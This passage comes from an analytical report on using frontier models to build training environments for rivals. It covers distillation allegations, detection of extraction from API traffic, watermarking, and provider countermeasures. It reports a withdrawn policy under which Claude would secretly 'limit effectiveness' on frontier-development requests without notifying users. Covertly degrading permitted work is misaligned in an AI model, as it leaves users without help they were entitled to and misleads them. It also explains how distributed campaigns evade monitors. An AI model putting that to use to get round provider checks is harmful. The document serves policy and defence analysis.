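| An agent that runs commands and reads the results | 200 | 10 million | 63% |

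The exchanges per environment are invented round numbers, but the contrast is realistic because an agent makes a new request after almost every command. At five exchanges each, 1% of Alibaba's total would be enough to build about 300,000 environments. The published totals are therefore consistent with building a very large number of environments or almost none.

The totals also cover only the use of Claude. A developer that split the work among several providers' models would look like a smaller customer in each provider's records, and only the developer would know how the parts fit together.

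### The joint advisory and OpenAI's memo

The US government made its own accusations on 8 September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. Anthropic's reports do not mention StepFun, but they do name Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies left out.

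The advisory lists reinforcement learning among the things that three of the companies distilled:

| Company | What it distilled, according to the advisory | Models named include |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot | Reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, software engineering, mathematics | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Alibaba | Software engineering, customer service dialogue, and the integration of reinforcement learning with fine-tuning and distillation | Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 |
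| MiniMax | Reasoning, reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, software engineering | Claude Opus, Gemini 3 Pro |

These entries don't explain what distilling reinforcement learning means. The companies could have obtained tasks and tests for environments from the models, had the models grade attempts, or asked them how to set up the training. The phrase fits all three readings well. The MiniMax entry adds that the company used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to write and improve its internal software, which might have included environments.

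The agencies report a total of billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. A billion tokens would be enough to build about 40,000 environments at the rate reported for *Envs-FORGE*, but only about 700 at the rate reported for *CLI-Gym*. The advisory does not break down this total by purpose, so it adds little to Anthropic's figures.

Some of the advisory's details are also careless. It says that DeepSeek used several US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those models include GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 had come out in January 2025. DeepSeek could have used the newer models for the versions of V3 it released later that year, but the dates can't be right as written. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and run, so its inclusion is weak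 evidence that Moonshot took anything restricted.

The NSA, CISA and FBI go further than Anthropic by calling distillation the core of these companies' strategy. That is hard to reconcile with Lambert's reading of the companies' published research. The disagreement may come partly from different definitions, since distillation covers a much larger share of the work if it includes writing tasks and tests.

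OpenAI complained to Congress about DeepSeek in a memo dated 12 February 2026. Mahmood, in written testimony to the House select committee on competition with China, cites it as a letter on "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". According to a Reuters report carried by The News, the memo says that DeepSeek employees wrote code to access US models and "obtain outputs for distillation in programmatic ways". This would ordinarily mean collecting answers for a model to imitate, but generated tasks and unit tests are also outputs, so the wording doesn't rule out generating training environments.

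According to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), the memo also alleges that DeepSeek developed more sophisticated methods of distillation. This summary comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favours stronger measures against China, and it mentions no tasks, tests or rubrics. The memo is therefore better evidence that DeepSeek automatically collected material from OpenAI's models than that it used those models to build environments.

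### Replies from the companies and the Chinese government

The companies have said little in public. Babu reported for Reuters in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to requests for comment in February. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, also did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. Alibaba had not answered the state-run Global Times when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in June.

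Chen and Zhang instead quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime. Tian says distillation is common throughout the industry and calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind the American companies. He is not disinterested either, since Anthropic accused SenseTime as well three months later.

After the White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In July, the Ministry of Commerce responded to accusations that Moonshot had distilled US models to build Kimi K3. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the ministry's statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, into English. The translators point out that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had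 distilled from American models while also arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries.

The ministry commented again the day after the joint advisory. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson also described distillation as a normal technical and commercial matter, and said the United States was politicising it to protect its dominance in AI and computing power.

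A company can deny distillation in general without addressing the narrower claims. Alibaba, for example, could truthfully deny that Qwen had learned to imitate Claude's answers even if it had used Claude to write tasks and tests. The argument that everyone distils defends the practice but doesn't reveal what any company did. A useful reply would name the model that wrote a company's training tasks, as many research papers on environments do.

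### Doubts about the evidence

An obvious objection is that Anthropic is judging its own competitors. iTiger's *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*, an article on an investor site, describes the February allegations as unsubstantiated claims by Anthropic alone. It also reports an argument that distillation transfers a model's function without copying data, and so resembles legal reverse engineering. That argument is about whether the conduct was lawful and doesn't cast doubt on whether it happened.

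Others question Anthropic's standing to complain. The iTiger article compares Anthropic to a thief crying "stop thief". Its headline attributes the jibe to Elon Musk, whose company develops the competing model Grok. Fortune (2026) discusses the February accusations alongside Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The settlement may make the complaint look hypocritical, but it is not evidence of what the Chinese companies used Claude for.

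Anthropic's policy aims are more relevant to how it presents the evidence. It supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and in its February report it argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for them because Chinese progress depends partly on American models. According to Uren, it also used its letter about Alibaba to ask for penalties against offending companies. Anthropic therefore has reasons to stress the largest totals and the most alarming uses. It has less reason to dwell on environment-building, which is harder to explain and sounds less like theft, so the short passages on it are poor evidence that the practice is rare.

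Unlike some outside commentators, Just Security, a forum on law and national security, takes the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic as showing that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone. Anthropic and the US agencies also name five of the same companies. This overlap is further evidence, but it would be stronger if the agencies had shown that they identified the companies independently, because the American developers had already been sharing their findings with the authorities.

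The requests are also hard to attribute to particular companies. Uren describes a grey market in which students, professors, software developers and hobbyists in China use American models through the same intermediaries as AI companies. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in accounts that it associated mainly with Alibaba. It says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, and in some cases traced accounts to individual researchers. But a mistake in dividing up shared traffic could assign millions of exchanges to the wrong company, and ordinary programmers also ask models to write unit tests.

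Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check how either company classified the requests. The logs contain customers' private data, which would make them difficult to publish, but a sample with personal details removed could show whether Claude was writing whole environments for Alibaba or fixing an engineer's code. Outsiders would still need the developer's own training records to tell whether its model was trained by attempting the tasks or by copying the solutions.

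## Whether environment-building can be recognised in API traffic

A provider, unlike outsiders, can read its logs and examine the content of each request, the pattern across many requests, and the identity of the accounts that sent them. Content alone is weak evidence of environment-building, because ordinary customers ask for the same kinds of exercises, programs, tests and marking schemes.

### What a single request shows

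A provider can run a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, over every prompt. Anthropic has one that is meant to detect attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning for use as training data. A developer building environments doesn't need to make unusual requests of that kind, because the author model's normal reply is what the developer wants.

| Part of the environment | A typical request | Who else might send it |
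| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Add a subtle bug to this function | A teacher setting a debugging exercise, or a team checking whether its tests catch errors |
| Software world | Write a small booking service with a database and sample records | A start-up making a prototype |
| Unit tests | Write inputs that would make a slow or careless program fail | Almost any programmer |
| Rubric | Turn this model answer into a list of weighted criteria | An examiner, or a company evaluating its own chatbot |

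The content of a request sometimes reveals its purpose. A coding agent might open a developer's file that calculates rewards or sets the number of rollouts per task. But this shows only that the customer does reinforcement learning. He et al. openly used Claude to write training puzzles for published research, and vendors build environments for sale. Anthropic needs environments too, so some people building them with Claude may be working for Anthropic.

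### Patterns across many requests

In February, Anthropic described three signs of distillation: a massive volume of requests concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that matches what is most valuable for training. It gave an example of a data-analysis prompt that looks harmless by itself but becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

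Environment-building requests tend to be repetitive, because a pipeline sends the same instructions over and over and changes only the seed material. A programmer usually works on a few related projects, but Yang and colleagues planted bugs in 128 separate ones. The order of requests can also be distinctive. Agent World Model made the same series of requests for every application, starting with the tasks and ending with the programs to check them. A builder of training environments moves on once the software works, whereas someone who wants to use the application usually comes back to extend it.

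But legitimate businesses also send repetitive requests. A company that sells automated test-writing may send the same template with every customer's code, and an education company may request marking schemes for thousands of exercises.

Concentration on one subject is a less reliable sign. The 20,000 medical rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write would form a noticeable block of medical requests, but Agent World Model's requests covered subjects from warehouses to vets. Looking for content that is valuable for training hardly narrows the search, because programming and tool use are valuable for training and also among the main things customers pay for.

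The joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI also tells providers to look for signs that don't depend on content: usage out of proportion to a subscription, new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and individual customers with the throughput of a large enterprise. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* calls these requests fairly conventional extensions of existing anomaly detection. The signs apply to environment-building as much as to distillation, but they also pick out legitimate heavy users. At its peak, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba used more than 3,500 accounts and averaged about 860 exchanges a day on each, which a programmer running several coding agents all day could match.

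A small environment-building project might not produce an unusual volume of API traffic. He et al. needed only about 800 requests to draft all their puzzle generators, not counting reviews and trial attempts.

### Building compared with judging

As an illustration, suppose a developer wants 20,000 tasks, each taking between 10 and 50 calls to an author model to draft, check and repair. The developer then trains a model on the tasks in five passes, with 16 rollouts per task in each pass. If a frontier model also judges the attempts, writing the tasks and judging the attempts compare as follows.

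| Job | Calculation | Calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building, with a few drafts and repairs | 20,000 × 10 to 50 | 200,000 to 1 million, once |
| Judging, one call per attempt | 20,000 × 16 × 5 | 1.6 million per training run |
| Building, with an agent that runs commands | 20,000 × 200 | 4 million, once |
| Judging, one call for each of eight criteria | 20,000 × 16 × 5 × 8 | 12.8 million per training run |

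Judging is probably easier to notice than task-writing because of the timing and content of its calls as well as their number. If each training step uses 128 tasks, the judge receives 2,048 attempts in a burst, then none until the next step. With one step every 20 minutes, the bursts would continue for about 11 days. Some training systems generate attempts continuously, which makes the bursts less distinct. The judge also receives each task and its rubric 80 times, in sets of 16, with a different answer each time. A model that writes tasks may process each one only in the few calls needed to write and repair it, and those calls don't have to keep pace with a training run.

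Building environments can take more API calls than judging attempts if an agent does the building. For example, an agent that makes 200 calls per environment would make more than a judge that reads each attempt once. The agent would also leave long records of failed commands and repairs, which reveal much more about the project than a single request for a rubric.

Either way, the totals are small compared with the largest known campaigns. At its peak, the traffic attributed to Alibaba reached a million calls in about eight hours. A provider that ranked suspicious customers by volume could easily put an environment-builder near the bottom.

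### Studies of detection from queries

Researchers have long tried to recognise model extraction, the copying of a model through its API, from users' queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes methods that compare a user's queries with normal ones or track changes in the user's behaviour. It finds that their effectiveness varies considerably with the kind of extraction, the model being copied and its legitimate users.

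Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare whole batches of traffic instead of judging queries one at a time. A small language model turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The detector then compares a batch of 1,500 new queries with batches of normal ones:

score = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the normal batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

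This measure is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If both batches come from the same mix of topics, the three averages nearly cancel. If the new batch contains many queries on an unusual topic, those queries resemble one another more than they resemble normal traffic, and the score rises. Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold by comparing normal batches with each other, so the method needs no examples of extraction.

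Across 14 combinations of extraction queries and normal traffic, the detector raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal batches. It caught every batch in which at least 25% of the queries came from an extractor. When the extractor's share was 10%, it caught 93.7% of batches, and at 5% it caught 59.0%. PRADA, an older method, caught 77.8% of batches made up entirely of extraction queries and raised false alarms on 7.3% of normal ones.

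Environment-building requests would usually make up a much smaller share of real traffic than extraction queries did in Liu and colleagues' tests. A million such requests out of a billion a month would be 0.1%, a fiftieth of the smallest share tested. The detector also did worse at low shares when the extraction queries resembled normal ones in meaning. Requests for unit tests on an API full of programming work would probably be hard to detect for the same reason.

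*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested detectors using simulated campaigns and real ChatGPT conversations from the public WildChat collection. Each campaign spread about 1,640 queries a week across 50 accounts so that no single account stood out. One monitor summarised the topics each account asked about, compared them with the previous four weeks, and looked for groups of accounts that had shifted in the same direction. On 17 weeks of held-out data, three versions of this monitor caught a campaign of maths problems in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, methods that examined one account at a time caught at most 1%.

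Detection rates depended heavily on the topic. In those earlier tests, one version of the monitor caught maths problems in 93% of weeks, programming problems in 62%, and a broad mix of instructions in 1%. Khilar also tried the MMD detector, which caught the maths campaign in 60% of weeks but raised false alarms in 11.6%, far above the 0.3% that Liu and colleagues had measured. Normal users change what they ask about from week to week, and a random sample of past traffic doesn't capture this.

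The monitor could not identify the purpose of the queries. One version raised the alarm in 87–88% of the final weeks when a few accounts ran a standard maths test on the model, as a customer comparing products might, and in 86% for the actual extraction campaign.

Khilar proves that such confusion sets a hard limit on detection. Suppose that in a fraction π of weeks, a legitimate group sends queries with the same statistical pattern as a campaign. If a detector may raise false alarms in at most a fraction α of weeks, then

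chance of catching the campaign ≤ α / π

With a 1% limit on false alarms and a legitimate look-alike every other week, the detector can catch the campaign at most 2% of the time. If a look-alike is always present, the maximum is 1%. University groups and vendors now build environments all the time, so detection of environment-building could be severely limited. But these maximums apply only if the queries are indistinguishable, and a large rival project might still differ from a research project in size or duration.

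The simulated campaigns also involved an unrealistically large share of the monitored accounts, 14–50%. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. A campaign using 50 of 100,000 accounts would have a share of 0.05%.

None of these experiments tests environment-building. Liu and colleagues' extraction queries were medical questions, reading exercises and passages based on Wikipedia, and Khilar's campaigns collected answers to maths, programming and general prompts. A direct test could mix requests from the published pipelines for writing bugs, applications, tests and rubrics into ordinary programming traffic, and measure how many of them a detector finds. It would also need legitimate testing and evaluation projects for comparison, because the customers running them are the ones a provider would be most likely to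 accuse by mistake.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector flags mostly innocent accounts if rivals' accounts are rare enough. Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a rival, and that a detector flags 90% of rivals' accounts and 0.1% of all others. Among a million accounts, 100 belong to rivals, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900, so only about 8% of its flags are correct.

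In general, if p is the share of accounts that belong to rivals, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of other accounts that it flags,

share of flags that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Catching every rival account would raise the share of flags that are correct to only about 9%. To make half the flags correct, the provider would have to reduce the false-positive rate, f, from 0.1% to 0.009%.

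*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic's classifier against reasoning extraction has a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Requests for unit tests overlap far more with ordinary work than reasoning extraction does, so a classifier for environment-building would probably flag many more innocent customers.

It also matters whether the false-positive rate applies to requests or accounts. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of requests, and these errors are independent, an innocent customer who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. A provider that banned accounts after a single flag would soon lose most of its busiest customers.

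### Linking accounts

Evidence that several accounts belong together makes each flag more informative. Suppose the provider sorts a million accounts into groups of ten that share a payment card or network address, and 1 group in 10,000 belongs to a rival. The provider acts against a group only if the detector flags at least three of its accounts. A rival's group almost always meets this condition. If innocent accounts trigger the detector independently, about one innocent group in eight million meets it, so more than 99% of the groups the provider acts against belong to a rival.

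But false flags on accounts in the same group are not independent. If one account at a testing company triggers the detector, the company's other accounts probably will too, because they do the same work. Suppose 1 innocent group in 1,000 legitimately builds environments and has most of its accounts flagged. Among the 100,000 groups, about 100 innocent groups and 10 rival groups would then have three or more flags, so only about 9% of the groups flagged this way would belong to rivals. Linking accounts removes the random errors, but the provider still has to tell rivals from legitimate environment-builders.

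A link to a known rival helps much more. If half of the accounts that share a payment card with a rival's known accounts also belong to that rival, the detector with a 90% catch rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate is right about 99.9% of the time when it flags one of them. The same detector's flags are more reliable here because rivals are common in this group.

Khilar's results also suggest combining content with other links between accounts. When one version of the monitor raised an alarm, 94–100% of the accounts it named belonged to the campaign, but it named only 12–31% of the campaign's accounts. When 30% of the campaign's accounts were already known, a search for accounts with similar shifts in topic recovered 96–100% of the campaign's accounts, though the search used ideal thresholds and the campaign's size was known.

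Timing can link accounts even when their requests have nothing in common. If eight programs take turns using 40 accounts, and each waits for a reply before sending its next request, no more than eight accounts are ever busy at once. When one account falls idle, another soon becomes busy. The total number of busy accounts therefore varies less than it would if 40 separate customers were using them. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, measures this with a ratio:

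R = variance of the total number of busy accounts / sum of the variances of the individual accounts

The ratio is near 1 for independent customers. If each of the eight programs is busy 80% of the time and picks accounts at random, the ratio is about 0.2. In one experiment with a small model on a private server, the ratio was 1.11 for simulated human users and 0.096 for a simulated campaign. A simulated company that legitimately spread its work over ten of its own accounts had a ratio of 0.097, almost the same as the campaign's.

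Khilar then gave the system 20% of a group's accounts and had it rank all the others by how well their timing fitted. Within 20 minutes, for four kinds of group among 742 accounts, it ranked a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen outsider 92–100% of the time. One of the four was again the legitimate company. For several other kinds, the figure was 64–81%. In an earlier run, the figure for a pool of agents using tools was 50%, no better than chance, which matters here because agents often build software worlds.

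A system can rank campaign members above outsiders most of the time and still produce a list with many errors. In that earlier run, members of one campaign ranked above outsiders 97% of the time when the system had 20% of the accounts and the full period's data. With 20 minutes of data, this fell to 94%, and only 72% of the accounts at the top of the list belonged to the campaign. A large API has hundreds of thousands of accounts, so many more outsiders would resemble campaign members by chance.

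A provider can also test a suspected link by experiment. For each request, it secretly flips a coin and, on heads, delays the end of the reply by 150 milliseconds. If the same program sends its next request through another account, the delayed reply makes that request late too. Because the provider made the coin flips, it can calculate exactly how likely the observed delays would be by chance. In two runs, none of 50 groups of simulated human users showed an effect that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The campaign that picked accounts at random and the legitimate company both showed a clear effect. Khilar concludes that timing shows that accounts share machinery, but not why they share it.

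### Naming the organisation behind the accounts

A provider needs evidence beyond the prompts to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts. In its February report, Anthropic says it used network addresses, request metadata (technical details sent with each request), signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It linked accounts it attributed to DeepSeek through shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans.

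Product plans are probably less useful for attributing environment-building, because a developer can keep an environment for months before using it, so the calls needn't come shortly before a release. Payment details, network addresses and request metadata are equally useful whatever the model is writing.

Anthropic's claims about Zhipu and Alibaba suggest that a provider can recognise at least some environment-building, but its September report doesn't explain how. The report says that Anthropic uses metadata and irregular activity to find accounts in proxy networks, which resell access, and then tries to attribute them to an organisation. Its investigators may therefore have understood what the requests were for only after they knew who was sending them. If so, the published cases are weak evidence that Anthropic could have found the same work in an account with no other suspicious signs.

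Shared intermediaries make attribution harder. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and the services that pass requests between them. This could connect parts of a project that look unimportant on their own, but each company would still need a reason to suspect its part.

Even if a provider correctly identifies its customer, it may not learn whose model is being trained. If a vendor uses a frontier model to write environments and sells them to several developers, the model's provider sees the vendor's real name, address and payment details, but only the vendor's sales records would show that one of the buyers was a rival.

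## What a provider can do about it

Most defences that providers announced in 2026 protect the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A developer that wants unit tests or a rubric doesn't need that reasoning, because the model's answer contains them.

### Hiding the reasoning

Claude's API returns the model's reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer sends back with the next message so that Claude has the full context. According to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before a block haven't changed since Claude produced it. If they have, the request fails, unless the customer has chosen to let the API drop the block. The check covers every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts created since 31 August 2026 on four other models.

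OpenAI announced similar measures in November. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the company's API discards later reasoning if someone edits an earlier message, and that classifiers check the model's tool calls for leaked reasoning. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

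Both companies have evidence that the reasoning is worth protecting. 许 reports that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%, a difference of 43 problems out of 500. But both models learned by imitation, so the experiment measures how much the reasoning helps with answer distillation.

Encryption can't protect a test suite in the same way. The ten calendar tests are ordinary visible text, and they would be useless to a customer who couldn't read them. Many environment pipelines would also be unaffected by the new check. Agent World Model, for example, repaired faulty programs by giving GPT-5 a summary of the error, which doesn't require the earlier reasoning. An agent that works for hundreds of steps and condenses its own history might need some changes, but so would any honest customer's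 agent that works the same way.

Hiding reasoning also makes a model less useful to customers. O'Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to monitor agents, since the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Hiding it may help against answer distillation, but it does almost nothing to stop a rival from using the model to build environments.

### What fell by 90 to 99 percent

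In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by "around 90 to 99 percent". Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the measure of this data as "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" and gives the same reduction as a factor of 10 to 100.

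A rival could therefore have obtained as many tasks, tests and rubrics as before without affecting the figure. It might have obtained more, since environments become relatively more attractive when reasoning is harder to get. There is no public evidence on whether that happened.

Some of the accompanying measures do affect environment-building. A ban, for example, stops everything that a rival does through an account, including writing tests. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of an attack starting. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that OpenAI bans thousands of linked accounts a week, sometimes tens of thousands.

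A ban immediately cuts off the rewards of a rival that uses a frontier model as a judge, but a rival that has already downloaded its environments can keep training with them. Anthropic also tightens usage limits for accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and it charges for requests that its safeguards block, but an account that asks only for tests escapes both penalties.

### Watermarks that pass into a trained model

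A provider can also mark its model's text and look for the mark later. In the kind of watermark that Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, used for their main experiment, a secret key and the previous two tokens determine a "green" list containing a quarter of the vocabulary. The provider adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for each green token. If the green tokens together had probability g, their new probability is

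g·e^δ / (g·e^δ + 1 − g)

With g = 0.25 and δ = 3, this rises from 25% to 87%. A reader sees ordinary prose, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. In N tokens of unmarked text, about a quarter should be green, and the test statistic is

z = (number of green tokens − 0.25N) / √(0.25 × 0.75 × N)

A model trained on marked text picks up a faint preference for the same tokens. Suppose it produces green tokens 25.5% of the time instead of 25%. In 200 tokens, that is one extra green token, too few to notice. In a million tokens, it is 5,000 extra, more than 11 standard deviations above what chance would produce. Sander and colleagues therefore scored up to millions of tokens, counting each repeated sequence only once.

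Researchers had Llama-2-chat-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, and fine-tuned a second model on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked pairs. They could detect the watermark in the second model even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked, and the probability of seeing so strong a signal by chance was below 1 in 100,000. This test requires the weights of the model being tested. Alibaba and several other accused companies publish the weights of many of their models. With only API access, detection is possible but much weaker.

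The provider doesn't need to know exactly which of its outputs the rival used. Even when only one in a thousand of the outputs on record had gone into the training set, a signal as strong as the one found would typically arise by chance only about once in 600,000 tries. But the mark doesn't make the text less useful to the rival. The second model averaged 15.8% on four benchmarks when none of its training text was marked and 15.7% when all of it was.

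*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) shows that a student model can learn to produce its teacher's watermark, but that later fine-tuning on normal text removes this ability.

Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, propose watermarking text with invented facts instead of word choices. They add passages about a fictitious entity, and a model trained on the text memorises the entity's attributes. The text's owner can then check for the watermark by questioning the model through an API. They designed the method for copyright holders, who control their own documents. To use it, an AI provider would have to put false statements into answers that customers rely on.

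### Why environments should leave a weaker mark

The green lists for different pairs of tokens are unrelated, so a model that has learned to prefer a green token after one pair has learned nothing about which tokens are green after any other pair. Sander and colleagues note that the trace appears only on sequences that were in the marked training text.

Reinforcement learning makes only the model's own attempts more probable, so watermarked text in a task, test or rubric could leave a trace in the model only indirectly. The watermark's secret key doesn't affect which attempts pass a unit test, and a judge is supposed to check for the content a rubric requires, not its exact wording.

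A faint trace might still reach the trained model. A model often repeats parts of a task in its answer, so some marked phrases would appear in successful attempts, and training would make them more probable. Sander and colleagues' test excludes sequences already in the prompt, so it would detect these phrases only if the model also started using them when they weren't in the prompt.

An invented fact might leave a stronger trace. If the correct answer to many tasks depended on the same fictitious supplier, training would reward the model for naming it. But training would do little to make the model memorise the supplier if the model could look it up in a database.

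Nobody appears to have published a test of this. In their main experiment, Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a model on marked instructions and answers, the case in which a mark should transfer best. If a rival fine-tunes its model on reference solutions that came with the environments, that is answer distillation, so the mark should show up as usual.

### Traces in published files

The environment files are easier to examine than the trained model. If a developer publishes its tasks and tests, the provider can run the ordinary watermark detector on them, which needs far less text than testing a trained model. A provider that has kept its logs can also search them for distinctive details from the files, such as an invented company, an odd function name or a long test input.

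Code carries a weaker watermark than prose, because detection depends on the model having several plausible tokens to choose from, and the rules of a programming language often leave only one. Some parts of an environment, such as the random grids in He and colleagues' puzzles and the expected outputs in *HardTests*, come from running programs and would carry no watermark.

A match shows which model wrote the files, which many research groups already disclose, but not who trained a model on them. If a company keeps its environments private, the provider has no files to examine.

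### Altering what a suspect receives

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" to make the results less useful. Altering unit tests this way could harm honest customers more than rivals.

Suppose the provider alters one of the calendar tests so that the expected output for meetings at 9:00–12:00 and 10:00–11:00 is 9:00–11:00 instead of 9:00–12:00. A rival with a good pipeline runs every test on a reference solution, sees the failure and discards the test. A programmer testing unfinished code usually has no reference solution. If their code is correct, it fails the test, and the obvious way to make it pass is to introduce a bug.

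Leaving out the test for nested meetings would be harder for the rival to notice, since every correct program would still pass. The trained model could learn the bug described earlier. But the honest programmer would be no safer and might release software with the same bug. About 92% of the flags from the illustrative detector in the discussion of API traffic were wrong, so with that detector, most of the damage would fall on innocent accounts.

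Altered rubrics would be even harder to detect, because no program can check whether a rubric is complete. But the agencies warn that the Chinese companies already use "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect countermeasures. Successful sabotage could also harm people outside the dispute, because a verifier with deliberate gaps rewards a model for exploiting them, and any behavior the model learned this way would affect its eventual users.

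In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". That aim is realistic for reasoning, which many customers can do without, but much less so for tests, because a good test is useful to a rival for the same reason it is useful to anyone else. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry group, acknowledges a similar problem with reasoning extraction, as each method it lists can also have benign uses.

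### The hidden safeguards on Fable 5

Anthropic tried a hidden restriction on Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes a policy in the model's system card, the document that sets out its tests and safeguards. Under the policy, Claude would identify "requests targeting frontier LLM development" and "limit effectiveness" without notifying the user. This caused an outcry because researchers could have received deliberately worse help without knowing it.

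In June 2026, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because people can probe them for weaknesses. Invisible ones could be narrower, which had let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. It now accepted that users should be able to see which safeguards are in place and why. Flagged requests would visibly go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

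The safeguards applied to a subject rather than to suspected rivals, so they could affect an academic as easily as a competitor. The quoted wording seems to cover a request to debug the program that calculates rewards in a large training run, and could also cover one that describes a whole set of environments for training a frontier model. A request for ten calendar tests doesn't mention any such purpose, so a safeguard that depends on the request's content would probably miss it.

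Sending a flagged request to Opus 4.8 also leaves the rival with a model capable of writing environments. Ping and colleagues got their large gains on customer service tasks with Opus 4.5, which is older still. The fallback would hinder the rival most on environments that only the newest model can build.

### Identity checks

Identity checks apply to environment-building as much as to distillation, because they don't depend on what the customer asks for. In February, Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it described as the routes people most often exploit to set up fraudulent accounts.

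Uren doubts that such checks will keep Chinese companies out. Intermediaries already supply foreign phone numbers, forged documents and, when needed, real people to complete the verification in person. They sell access to Claude at 70–90% below the official price, partly because some also sell their customers' requests and replies to developers as training data. Anthropic found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

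Stricter checks raise the price of each account, which matters less for environment-building than for a distillation campaign that needs thousands of them. A developer building environments does need working access, though. It can buy other people's conversations and copy the answers, but it can't use old logs to have a frontier model write and repair a particular set of tests. (It could try to rebuild environments from the conversations, as Xiaomi allegedly did with its own customers' sessions.)

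A check also doesn't stop vendors that give their real names and sell to rivals, and a developer that runs an open-weight author model on its own computers doesn't need an account.

### Contract terms

Anthropic says its Usage Policy and Terms of Service prohibit "industrial-scale illicit distillation". Whether that covers a test suite depends on the definition of distillation, which the companies have defined in several ways. The broadest definition comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026. The table applies three definitions, and the wording of the Fable 5 policy, to environment-building and to a coding assistant's help with training software. The definitions come from public announcements, but a court would look at the contract itself.

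| Wording | Unit tests or a rubric | Help with training code |
| --- | --- | --- |
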